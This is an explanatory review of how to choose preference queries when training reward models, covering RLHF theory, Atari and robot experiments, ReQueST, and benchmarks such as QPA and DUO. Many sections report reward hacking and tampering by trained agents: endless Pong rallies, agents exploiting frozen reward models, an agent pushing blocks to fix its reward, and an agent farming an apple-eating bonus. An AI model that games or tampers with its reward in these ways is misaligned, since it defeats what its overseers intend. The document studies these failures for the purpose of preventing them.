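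Two-stage training needs only local coverage, which limits the density ratio for policies within a certain KL distance of the start. It measures the penalty on the policy's own samples, so it notices when the policy begins to produce the third response. If the learned rewards never exceed R′ in size, the trained policy's KL distance is at most 2R′/τ, and its regret is at most of the order of

C(local) × √(mean squared reward error)

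The bound for DPO has the same form with the larger, global constant. Both bounds can be too weak to use. In the running example, the trained policy alone makes C(local) at least 957, so the expression is at least 957 × 0.158, or about 150, even though no score exceeds 5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a modest KL distance can occur with an enormous density ratio, which is the source of the problem.

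Both methods in the comparison use the same fixed labels, so this result doesn't support collecting labels online or show which behaviour to label next. "Online" here refers to the fresh, unlabelled samples that two-stage training uses to compute scores and the penalty. The theorem shows that these samples help keep the policy near the data.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, do address new labels. They studied a version of DPO that repeatedly samples from the current policy, gets those samples labelled, and retrains. If each batch is large enough, the first one moves the policy closer to the target, samples from the improved policy cover the target better, and the next batch is therefore more informative. To reach an error of ε, the labels needed grow roughly as

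offline: C / ε²

current policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

where R limits how far the policy's parameters can move. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants that may be large, this gives 100,000 labels offline and about 3,900 with current-policy sampling.

This is the best theoretical support for current-policy queries, because the policy needs no special exploration. But C remains in the formula, so the first batch still has to be large enough to learn something about outputs the starting policy rarely produces. The proof also assumes that the ideal policy is a simple function of a fixed list of features, so labels on common outputs can correct errors on rare ones that share their features. Those labels would not correct a flaw confined to one odd kind of output.

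Kim and colleagues also removed C by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated in advance to minimise the largest prediction variance across the features. With this mix, two rounds are enough. This is a theoretical argument for combining diverse samples with the policy's current behaviour, at least when the relevant features are known and the calculation over all prompts is feasible.

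### Optimism as a reason to seek uncertainty

Uncertainty-seeking has its own theory, based on a principle called optimism. Many reward functions may fit the labels about equally well, and an optimistic learner acts on the one that predicts the highest achievable reward. The resulting policy is good if that prediction is right. If that prediction is wrong, the next labels should reveal the error. Regret bounds limit the total reward lost over T rounds, compared with always following the best policy. When this total grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many rounds.

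*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) turns the principle into a practical training objective. It fits the reward model to the labels and adds a bonus for reward functions under which the best policy would score highly. This avoids explicitly estimating the uncertainty of each response. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) instead adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the reward and extends the theory beyond KL penalties.

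Earlier bounds of this kind contain a factor that grows exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* traces this factor to the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, two responses that are 5 and 8 points better than a weak opponent beat it 99.3% and 99.97% of the time, and detecting that difference of 0.6 percentage points would take many labels. When the two are compared with each other, the better one wins 95% of the time. An uncertain response therefore makes a good query only when its opponent is of similar quality.

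The paper's method, SE-POPO, puts this into practice in four steps:

1. It samples one response from the current policy and one from a fixed opponent policy, and a labeller compares them.
2. It updates the policy with a bonus for how often it is predicted to beat the opponent, where earlier methods gave a bonus for predicted reward.
3. After T rounds, the resulting policy becomes the new opponent.
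4. It repeats the process about R_max times.

A lemma links win rates to rewards. If a response is at most 1 point better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 × R_max times its shortfall in win rate. A weak opponent breaks that condition, but beating a weak opponent nearly every time yields a policy that is better by a constant amount. Repeating this brings the opponent close enough for the lemma to apply. The number of labels needed to get within ε of the best policy then grows as

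d × R_max⁷ × log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²

where d is the number of features.

Removing the exponential resolves a question that earlier work had left open, but the seventh power that replaces it can be larger. At R_max = 10 it is 10 million, while e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If the older factor is exactly e to the power R_max, the new one is smaller only above about 21 points, a reward gap at which the weaker response would win roughly one comparison in a billion. The bounds omit constants, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the formula alone is a poor reason to expect large savings on ordinary tasks.

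The experiments used a simplified bonus because the full one required slow sampling during training. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on prompts like those in training, against 72.4% for an otherwise similar method that only sampled from the current policy. In a separate test that supports the point about opponents, pairing two responses from the current policy led to a 91.2% win rate over the base model after three rounds, compared with 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The simplified bonus also encourages longer responses, which adds a small incentive unrelated to quality.

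### What the optimism bounds assume

An optimistic learner can also choose the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with one good response and two equally bad ones. The learner is unsure how each bad response compares with the good one, so it favours both bad responses. But it draws both responses in each comparison from its own policy, so it keeps comparing the bad responses with each other and learns nothing about the good one. With probability at least 16%, it stays at least half a point below the best objective for around e^(R_max/τ)/2 rounds. When R_max/τ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

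Using the starting policy as a permanent opponent can fail too, because a very weak opponent loses almost every time. Like SE-POPO, Li and Yan's method keeps improving the opponent, comparing a response from the newest policy with one from the policy just before it. Their regret bound avoids exponential factors, but they proved it only for choosing among a fixed list of responses, with no prompts. When choosing queries, scoring each response's uncertainty separately isn't enough, because a label reduces uncertainty only about the gap in reward between the two responses.

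Optimism may be unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analysed a learner that trains on its best current estimate and compares its responses with the starting policy's. With a KL penalty, its total regret grows only with the logarithm of T, because the penalty keeps every candidate policy within a fixed density ratio of the starting policy, so ordinary sampling eventually reaches every output that matters. But the bound for general preferences includes a factor of e^β for quantities between 0 and 1. Rewards between 0 and 5 at β = 2 correspond to β = 10 on that scale, which makes the factor about 22,000. A learner could therefore satisfy the bound and still spend a long time producing the overrated output in the running example.

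Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved that total regret stays bounded however long training lasts. Even when all comparisons come from the starting policy, the error falls exponentially as their number grows. Regret here measures only the response that the reward model ranks highest, not the mix of responses that the policy produces. The proof also requires a minimum gap between the best response and the rest. It shows that the key constants exist but doesn't calculate them, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels are enough.

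Nearly all these results assume realisability, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward. Optimism relies heavily on this assumption, because it ensures that labels eventually rule out every overestimate of reward that the policy acts on. Without it, the labels may rule out every function that is right about some behaviour, leaving the learner certain of a wrong reward for that behaviour. SE-POPO's main proof also assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features, though an appendix extends it to more general models.

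The uncertainty in these theorems also differs from ensemble disagreement. For a new query, Wu and colleagues divide the difference between two functions' predictions by how much the functions differ on past queries. The uncertainty is the largest such ratio for any two functions in the set. Ensemble disagreement compares only the three or so functions that training happened to find. In the earlier five-query example, all three models wrongly preferred the first clip of query C. The theoretical measure would still have flagged C if any function in the set fitted the past labels and preferred the second clip.

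Finding such a function means searching the whole set, which is impractical for a large neural network. A very flexible network can also fit the existing labels and still predict almost anything about an unfamiliar response. Nearly everything unfamiliar then counts as uncertain, and the rule becomes much like choosing by novelty. A more restricted set makes the measure more selective but is more likely to leave out the true reward.

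## Experiments that freeze the reward model or train it before the agent acts

The simplest plan is to collect every label first, then train the policy against the finished reward model. Early deep-learning experiments tested versions of this plan on simulated robots and Atari games. Both have a true score that the agent never saw, so researchers could tell when a policy gained predicted reward without doing the task well.

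### Labels at the start compared with labels throughout

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, covered eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. People compared two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to answer. They answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In other runs, a program answered instead and always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

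The first labels came from an untrained policy acting at random, which supplied a quarter of the total for robots and 500 labels for each Atari game. The rest arrived during training at a falling rate. For Atari, the rate after T million frames was roughly proportional to

5 / (5 + T)

so it had halved by 5 million frames. The team chose queries by ensemble variance, with three reward models scoring ten times as many pairs as the labellers would see.

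With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With simulated labels, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. The method also worked where no reward function existed. With 900 labels given in under an hour, one team member taught a one-legged robot to do backflips.

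The team then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated labels. In one test they gathered labels only at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The team explained that the policy had drifted, changing the distribution of states the agent visited, and that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

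A random Pong player misses the ball far more often than it wins a point. The early clips would have contained many lost points and few winning shots, enough to teach a reward model that missing is bad but not that scoring is good. If the reward model only penalises misses, an endless rally is a perfect strategy. The team didn't test this explanation, but it fits what the agents did. The failure is mild, and it isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because an agent that never loses a point outscores the random policy it started from.

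Another test chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement. Random selection did better in some tasks. Each robot result averaged only five runs and each Atari result three, so small differences between the two rules mean little, but the test showed no consistent benefit from choosing by disagreement.

### Freezing a reward model that had already worked

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and up to 6,800 labels. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a learned reward. The team picked clips uniformly at random. They would have preferred to pick clips by uncertainty, but ensemble estimates of it had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed the reward model's updates.

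For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though training should be easier when the reward model no longer changes. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The failure in these games was plainly overoptimisation, since predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

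This result is more worrying than the Pong rallies because the labels came from the whole of a successful run, including its competent later stages, and not just from early play. The most likely explanation is that the reward model was accurate enough along the path that one agent had taken, but the new agent took a different path. Ibarz and colleagues also found that their reward models generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so predicted reward could arrive slightly too early or too late. Suppose a model gives the reward for a treasure just before the agent picks it up. An agent that always picks up the treasure gets the right total, but another agent could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the treasure and retreating.

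In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) use the term "relearning failure" for cases where a reward model learned alongside a good policy can't train a new one. They reproduced such failures in small tabular problems and in continuous control, and found that the severity could depend on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in the dataset. They recommend routinely testing a reward model by training new policies with it, because evaluating only the policy it was learned alongside can miss the fault.

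A frozen reward that passes that test can still become unsafe with more optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a way to correct a faulty reward function using preferences. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the researchers had used while learning the correction.

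Freezing the reward model sometimes works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline that fits a reward model to early data and then freezes it while the policy keeps training. This was sufficient when the early data captured the true reward. In a task called Absent Supervisor, the early data did not capture it, and the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

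### How continued labelling repairs a loophole

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. They explain that when feedback continues, an agent that discovers a behaviour the reward model overrates does it more often, so it appears in the clips sent for labelling. The labeller prefers the other clip, and the next update lowers the behaviour's predicted reward, so the agent no longer benefits from it. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it.

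The repair depends on the loophole becoming common enough to appear in the sample. Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the labelling rate fell much as it had in the 2017 experiments, which works out at about 50 pairs of clips per round at the start and about five at the end. A late round of five pairs, or ten clips, has about a 10% chance of including the loophole if 1% of the agent's clips show it, and an 89% chance if 20% do. Late in training, the agent may therefore exploit an error heavily before anyone labels it. In the experiments with human labellers, people labelled clips only about every six hours, which added a delay of roughly 12 rounds of training.

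The team still saw temporary reward hacking under continued labelling, especially when the labels were noisy. Scores dropped while predicted reward rose, then recovered. In an Atari game, a temporary collapse wastes only some computing time.

New labels also can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent then sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the mistake. The 2026 baseline described above had a more direct version of this problem. The available training signal was the faulty reward itself, so the researchers had to freeze the reward model. If it had kept learning, it would have learned the bonus for hacking too.

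### What the timing of labels leaves open

In the 2017 test, spreading the labels across training instead of collecting them all at the start also changed the behaviour that people judged, since later clips came from a better policy. The total number of labels was about the same, so the result supports labelling the policy's current behaviour over labelling only its early behaviour. The frozen-model test also shows that a reward model trained on a full run's worth of labels may still be unreliable for a different agent.

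Neither experiment shows which query rule is best once labelling is continuous. Apart from the expert recordings, every clip in both studies came from the agent's own behaviour. The teams compared uniform sampling with a disagreement rule that only re-ranked those clips, so both rules were versions of current-policy sampling. Neither team tried novelty or trained a copy of the policy ahead of time to see where optimisation would lead. The comparisons also measured game scores and task returns, so a rule that reduced hacking without speeding up learning would have shown no benefit. Later robot-control benchmarks compare more of the rules under continuous labelling.

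The 2017 study trained its Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight, whereas Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs. Discarding old labels makes a reward model follow the policy more closely, but it could also let the policy exploit an old loophole again. Neither team compared the two approaches, although discarding labels, like the query rule, affects which behaviour the reward model learns from.

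### Labelling imagined behaviour before the agent acts

With continued labelling, the agent has to make each mistake before anyone can correct it, which is a drawback outside a game. Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) for cases where some mistakes are unacceptable. The method first learns a simulator of the environment from random behaviour or recordings of an expert acting safely. It then generates trajectories in the simulator, the user labels every step, and the reward model trains on the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only once the user is satisfied with the reward model.

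The search is the one described earlier, in which λ sets how much realism matters, but predicted reward is only one of its four objectives. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe what each one produced in a car-racing game after the reward model was fully trained:

| What the search maximises | Purpose | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
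| Disagreement within an ensemble | Find the most informative labels | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the model overrates | Drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Minus predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Distance from labelled trajectories | Cover a wide range of states | Stays still |

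Maximising predicted reward amounts to optimised-policy sampling carried out entirely in simulation.

The clearest test was a small navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. Agents started near the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. The baselines collected labels on real behaviour, either random or from an agent maximising the current reward model. The reward-maximising agent found the goal quickly and stopped exploring, so the labelled behaviour was unlikely to include the trap. With simulated users, ReQueST cut the crash rate in the final test from about 90% to almost zero as the number of queries grew, while the baseline agents kept crashing in roughly 70% to 90% of runs. In the car-racing game, ReQueST's reward peaked at nearly 1,700 and the baselines stayed under 1,000.

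That navigation task is close to a worst case for queries about the current policy's behaviour, because the danger lies in states the training policy has no incentive to visit. When Reddy and colleagues removed the difference between training and test conditions, ReQueST had no advantage. These results support asking about behaviour beyond the current policy's when the agent will later face unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that doing so is more efficient in general.

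They also tested for reward hacking by looking at false positives, cases where the model predicts a high reward for behaviour that doesn't deserve it. Their method could correct these errors before the agent acted. This is an advantage over the Atari experiments, where a loophole had to become common before it could be repaired. But the method can find only loopholes that its simulator can represent.

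The team repeated the experiments with different subsets of the four objectives and different values of λ. No objective was always the most useful. Their ranking and the best balance between realistic and informative queries both changed with the task and the amount of data already collected. These results support using several kinds of query rather than one, but they don't show how to set the proportions for a new task.

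### The same method in a 3D world with human labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent had to collect three apples, in one version on a platform it could fall off. Contractors spent 160 hours recording careful exploration to train the simulator and another 10 hours labelling. They drew a curve rating each moment of a clip, which the team calls a reward sketch, rather than comparing clips. The first 500 sketches covered random behaviour in the simulator. The next 200 covered invented trajectories, half maximising predicted reward and half minimising it. The team did not use the uncertainty or novelty objectives.

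The resulting method had 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations during training than a standard agent learning by trial and error. All of its training violations were falls by the contractors while they recorded their exploration. The standard agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to avoid the edge. But it learned the task better, eating all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

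In a second version, the distance between two blocks in the arena encoded the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value for the rest of the episode, and it collected almost no apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It took its reward from a learned model, so moving the blocks couldn't raise it. The result is an example of reward tampering, but it provides little evidence about query rules.

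The experiment also can't show how much the 200 invented trajectories contributed, because Rahtz and colleagues drew the sketches from a mixture of random and optimised clips. They varied only the number of sketches, and performance levelled off at around 250. There is better evidence that random clips alone are a poor source of labels for rare events. Only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories showed the agent eating an apple. When the team replaced the sketches with simple labels of good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model had about ten examples of success to learn from, and the agent struggled to eat even one apple consistently.

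The agent could still exploit one loophole. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, which would have encouraged the agent to stand beside one forever, so the team added a programmed bonus for eating it. The program detected eating by a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop. The agent learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away so that the prediction fell, and then turn back and do it again. The search for high-reward queries had optimised only the learned reward, while the agent was also trained on the bonus. Such a search has to optimise the whole reward that the final agent will receive, including any hand-written part.

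Asking about imagined behaviour also made the reward model harder to evaluate. Its error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the labelled clips didn't represent the states the agent visited once deployed. The team therefore chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the real environment, which defeats the purpose if acting there is dangerous. Apples in the simulator also flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours, which made them hard to label.

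Even so, this is the strongest case for querying beyond the current policy. If a single fall is unacceptable, current-policy queries can't teach an agent about the edge, because someone or something has to fall first. The team repeated the training without any of the recordings in which a contractor had made an unsafe move, and the agent was about as safe, so labels on near misses were enough. They won't be enough for every danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor gives no warning before it lets go, and people can't label a form of tampering they don't recognise.

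### Whether the early failures apply to language models

The 2017 agents had no KL penalty to keep the policy near the behaviour that people had labelled, so the policy could move to behaviour that the reward model scored wrongly. Some readers have argued that this is enough to explain why the early labels failed. The reward models were also tiny, with two layers of 64 units for the robot tasks and four small image-processing layers followed by one layer of 64 units for Atari. A reward model built on a large language model already contains much knowledge about text, so it may generalise better from a few thousand labels.

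The objection is a good one for Pong, but the missing penalty may matter less than the starting policy. The Pong agents began by acting at random, and a penalty for leaving that behaviour would have kept them bad at the game. A language model already writes fluent answers at the start, some of them good, so labels on its first outputs cover much more of what the trained policy will do than labels on a random Pong player could. This matches the condition in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that a frozen reward model is enough when the early data capture the true reward.

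The 2018 failures are harder to dismiss because those reward models had labels from competent play, and the training method included a term that favoured the expert's actions in the recorded situations. That term is a much looser restraint than a KL penalty. The reward models were still small, so the argument about network size still applies.

A KL penalty also limits hacking but does not rule it out, as the earlier example of a single overrated output showed. The summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues overoptimised despite a KL penalty and a large reward model, which stayed fixed while each policy trained. In October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found that preference-based reward models for language models were still easily hacked. Its remedy, Dynalize, looks for hacking while the policy trains and penalises what it finds,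 much as continued labelling did in Atari.

None of the robot or Atari experiments varied the KL penalty or the size of the reward model, so they can't show how much either would have helped. Labels gathered once from a capable language model can probably support a modest amount of optimisation. The Pong rallies don't show how much, and finding out requires experiments that collect new labels on a language model's outputs as its policy changes.

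## Robot-control benchmarks that compare query rules

Early studies of games and robots compared only two query rules, random choice and ensemble disagreement. From 2021, researchers tested more rules on a shared set of simulated robot tasks, and labelling continued as the agent trained. A program usually labels the behaviour using the simulator's true reward, so repeating an experiment with a different rule takes computing time but no human labelling.

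### B-Pref and its simulated teachers

Most of this work builds on B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. In its four tasks, a two-legged robot and a four-legged one (Quadruped) have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The walking score is the agent's true return divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, and the arm score is the success rate.

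Real labellers are imperfect, so the team wrote six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often errs on close pairs |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same |
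| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The main agent used PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021. A PEBBLE agent first explores without any labels, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that its first clips show some variety. It then keeps its experience in a replay buffer and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. This reduces the time the agent needs in the environment, but the buffer mixes its current behaviour with behaviour it has since abandoned.

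Lee and colleagues compared query rules on Quadruped only, with 1,000 or 2,000 labels and ten runs per setting. Disagreement and entropy gave the highest returns. Coverage sampling, the k-centre method described earlier, did no better than uniform sampling. Two hybrid rules, which shortlisted uncertain queries and then chose a spread-out subset, gave lower returns than uncertainty alone.

Entropy's success is a little surprising, because the rule tends to select ties. With the Equal teacher, both uncertainty rules drew more ties than the others but still produced higher returns. A tie is still useful, since it trains the reward model to bring the two scores closer together. On Quadruped, agents even did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the oracle, which has to pick a winner however trivial the difference. But a person may not recognise ties as quickly or consistently as these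 programs do.

The team also varied how many labels each session received while keeping the total the same. Starting with twice or half as many made no big difference on most tasks, but wrong labels often led to poor performance.

### Stale queries as an explanation for small gains

Hu and colleagues set out to explain why elaborate query rules often beat random choice only marginally, citing the original PEBBLE paper and the 2018 Atari experiments as examples. In B-Pref, the uncertainty rules were clearly better than random choice on Quadruped, but the 2017 robot and game experiments found no consistent benefit from disagreement.

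The proposed explanation is that the rules select behaviour the agent no longer produces. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple navigation task, where an agent crosses a flat square to reach the far corner. The agent received eight labels, one per session, each comparing two five-step clips. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling both tended to pick clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Sampling recent clips kept the comparisons close to the agent's actual path, and the agent learned markedly better.

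The team then looked for the same problem on three harder tasks by calculating how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each queried clip. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries. When the team restricted PEBBLE's queries to recent trajectories, without the other parts of their method, both the likelihood and the returns rose.

Stale queries can't be the whole explanation, though. Hu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning methods that train only on fresh experience avoid the problem, because they have only fresh clips to compare. The 2017 experiments used such methods, and choosing queries at random still beat choosing them by disagreement on some tasks. Something else must have limited disagreement there, perhaps poor uncertainty estimates.

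### Query-policy alignment

The method that Hu and colleagues propose, query-policy alignment (QPA), changes three parts of PEBBLE:

1. It draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and uses one reward model instead of three.
2. It takes half of each training batch from those same trajectories and half from the whole buffer, so the agent updates its value estimates more often where the labels are. The team calls this hybrid replay.
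3. It cuts each labelled pair of 50-step clips into 20 pairs of snippets, 35 to 45 steps long, and gives all of them the original label. Some of those labels will be wrong, because the cut can remove the part that made a clip better.

The experiments covered six tasks with simulated walkers and runners and three with a robot arm, with an oracle teacher and five runs per method. Besides PEBBLE, the comparison included SURF, which lets the reward model label pairs that it is already confident about. Some of the final scores, with standard deviations, were:

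| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Drawer open, 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
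| Door open, 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three label-trained methods on each of the nine tasks, which would be unlikely by chance. The evidence is much stronger on some tasks than on others. On Walker walk, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is more than four times its standard error, if the reported spread reflects variation between the five runs. On Quadruped walk, the lead is 179 points, with a standard error of about 190. On the robot-arm tasks, the leads over PEBBLE are only 5 to 7 percentage points, with very wide spreads.

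The two query rules also differed less than the labels "recent" and "old" suggest. On most tasks, QPA chose queries from the last 10 trajectories and PEBBLE from the last 100. On Door open, QPA used a pool of 60, which makes the two rules quite similar and may be one reason for the small gap.

QPA changes three things, so its lead can't be credited to query choice alone. The team added the components to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries helped on their own, and the full result required combining them with hybrid replay. Data augmentation helped on most tasks, but not all. Hybrid replay without recent queries gave slight gains on some tasks, so part of the improvement comes from how the agent is trained rather than which behaviour is labelled.

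The researchers also tested the objection that asking only about recent behaviour leaves too little exploration. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. They concluded that searching for high-reward regions this way wastes labels, because the buffer contains such regions only by chance.

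That conclusion is sound for random draws from old experience. But a replay buffer holds the agent's past behaviour, mostly from worse policies, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour that the policy will reach later. Queries from an optimised copy of the policy also fall outside its current behaviour, but training is moving the policy towards them. The experiment did not include such queries, or queries chosen for novelty.

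QPA's performance also depended on how many recent trajectories were in the pool. With only five, QPA did not always improve, and Hu and colleagues suggest that clips from such a small pool may be too similar for informative comparisons. With 50, it lost its advantage on Quadruped run.

On the two Quadruped tasks, QPA agents at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving after labelling ended. When the team continued labelling throughout training, QPA often stayed ahead for longer, and on Quadruped run it reached a higher score than the true-reward agent. The team suggests that the learned reward can reflect longer-term consequences than the true reward, which scores each step. In the navigation task, for instance, the learned reward penalised detours more sharply. Policy drift could explain the stagnation if the reward model was accurate only near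 the last labelled behaviour, though an agent can also stop improving for other reasons.

### DUO and the case for combining rules

Feng and colleagues think that labels are wasted on stale clips, on pairs chosen by uncertainty scores that include noise in the labeller's answers, and on batches full of near-duplicates. Their method, DUO (diverse, uncertain, on-policy), deals with these problems in sequence by applying the likelihood, range and clustering rules described earlier. It then sends the labeller one pair from each cluster.

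DUO otherwise follows PEBBLE, without QPA's hybrid replay or data augmentation, so it is a cleaner test of query choice. The experiments compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other PEBBLE-based methods on seven tasks, with five runs each. The budgets were 200 labels for Walker walk and Cheetah run, 400 for Window open, 1,000 for Quadruped walk, 4,000 for Drawer open and Door open, and 10,000 for sweeping an object into a hole.

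DUO reached the best final performance on five of the seven tasks, and on Quadruped walk it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. QPA finished slightly ahead on Cheetah run. All the methods ended at a similar level on Door open, but DUO needed only about 2,760 labels there, while the others used almost their whole label budgets. QPA also did a little better than DUO with the Mistake teacher on Quadruped, possibly because a wrong answer does more damage on a query where the reward models strongly disagree.

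The number of clusters depends on the data, so DUO often asks fewer questions per session than it is allowed to. Its labels therefore last longer into training, and its advantage might come from this timing. The researchers checked this on Quadruped walk by changing the other methods' settings until their labelling lasted about as long. With the same number of labels spread over more of training, all the other methods produced better policies, though DUO still did best. This agrees with the 2017 experiment in which gathering labels only at the start worked badly.

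Removing any one of DUO's three components reduced its performance. This helps explain Hu and colleagues' puzzle, since it suggests that uncertainty is useful for choosing among clips that are already relevant to the current policy. QPA misses some of that benefit because it draws randomly from recent trajectories.

The filter that would have removed query C in the earlier example is a concern for preventing reward hacking. Dropping pairs on which all the reward models agree makes sense if the aim is to learn quickly from few labels, but it can also drop pairs on which the models share a mistake. This would show up in the benchmark only if the mistake lowered the final return.

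Feng and colleagues also tested DUO with a real person, who already knew the task. Quadruped had to stand and wave its right hind leg, a behaviour with no ready-made reward function. After 150 answers, the DUO agent performed the movement in all ten evaluations, while a PEBBLE agent trained with the same number of answers could hardly stand up. All ten evaluations tested the same trained agent, so they are weak evidence of how often a new training run would succeed. The test also left out QPA and random selection from recent clips, which would have been harder to beat than PEBBLE.

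### When current behaviour is too narrow

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in the later paper *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, also choose queries by their likelihood under the current policy, but they warn that this rule alone gives the agent overly local guidance. The model overfits to its early feedback, which leads to overestimated values.

Their method, PoLiCER, therefore resets both the reward model and the critic, the network that estimates future reward, during training. It uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset them. A reset removes biases that a network picked up from its first few labels, so later labels can have more influence. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on a range of locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

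This is a useful qualification to QPA because it comes from researchers who accept the case for current-policy queries. But a reset only changes how the reward model learns from its labels, not which behaviour they cover. If no labelled clip shows a loophole, resetting the model adds no information about it. Overestimated values are also related to reward hacking but distinct from it, since a critic can overestimate the reward a policy will collect even when the reward model is perfect.

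*PB²* instead widens the set of behaviours available for comparison. It trains a population of three agents on one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises predicted reward, as a QPA agent would. For the others, the reward at each state s is

predicted reward + λ × log q(i given s)

where q is a separate network's estimate of the probability that agent i was the one that visited the state. The bonus pays each agent for behaviour that is easy to tell apart from the others'. An agent receives it only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't earn the bonus by being merely strange.

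In one navigation run, QPA and the population method started with the same four labels, which led both towards the wrong part of the space. After 20 labels, QPA was still there, and its queries covered small variations on the same poor route. The population method had found a way to the goal because one of its agents had gone elsewhere and the labeller had preferred the result.

The averages are more mixed. On the navigation task with four labels, the population's return was −211 and QPA's was −406 (closer to zero is better). With ten labels, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. In a maze, the population did worst of the five methods with 8 labels but best with 20, at 146 compared with 111 for QPA. Each figure is an average of five runs, and many of the standard deviations are large.

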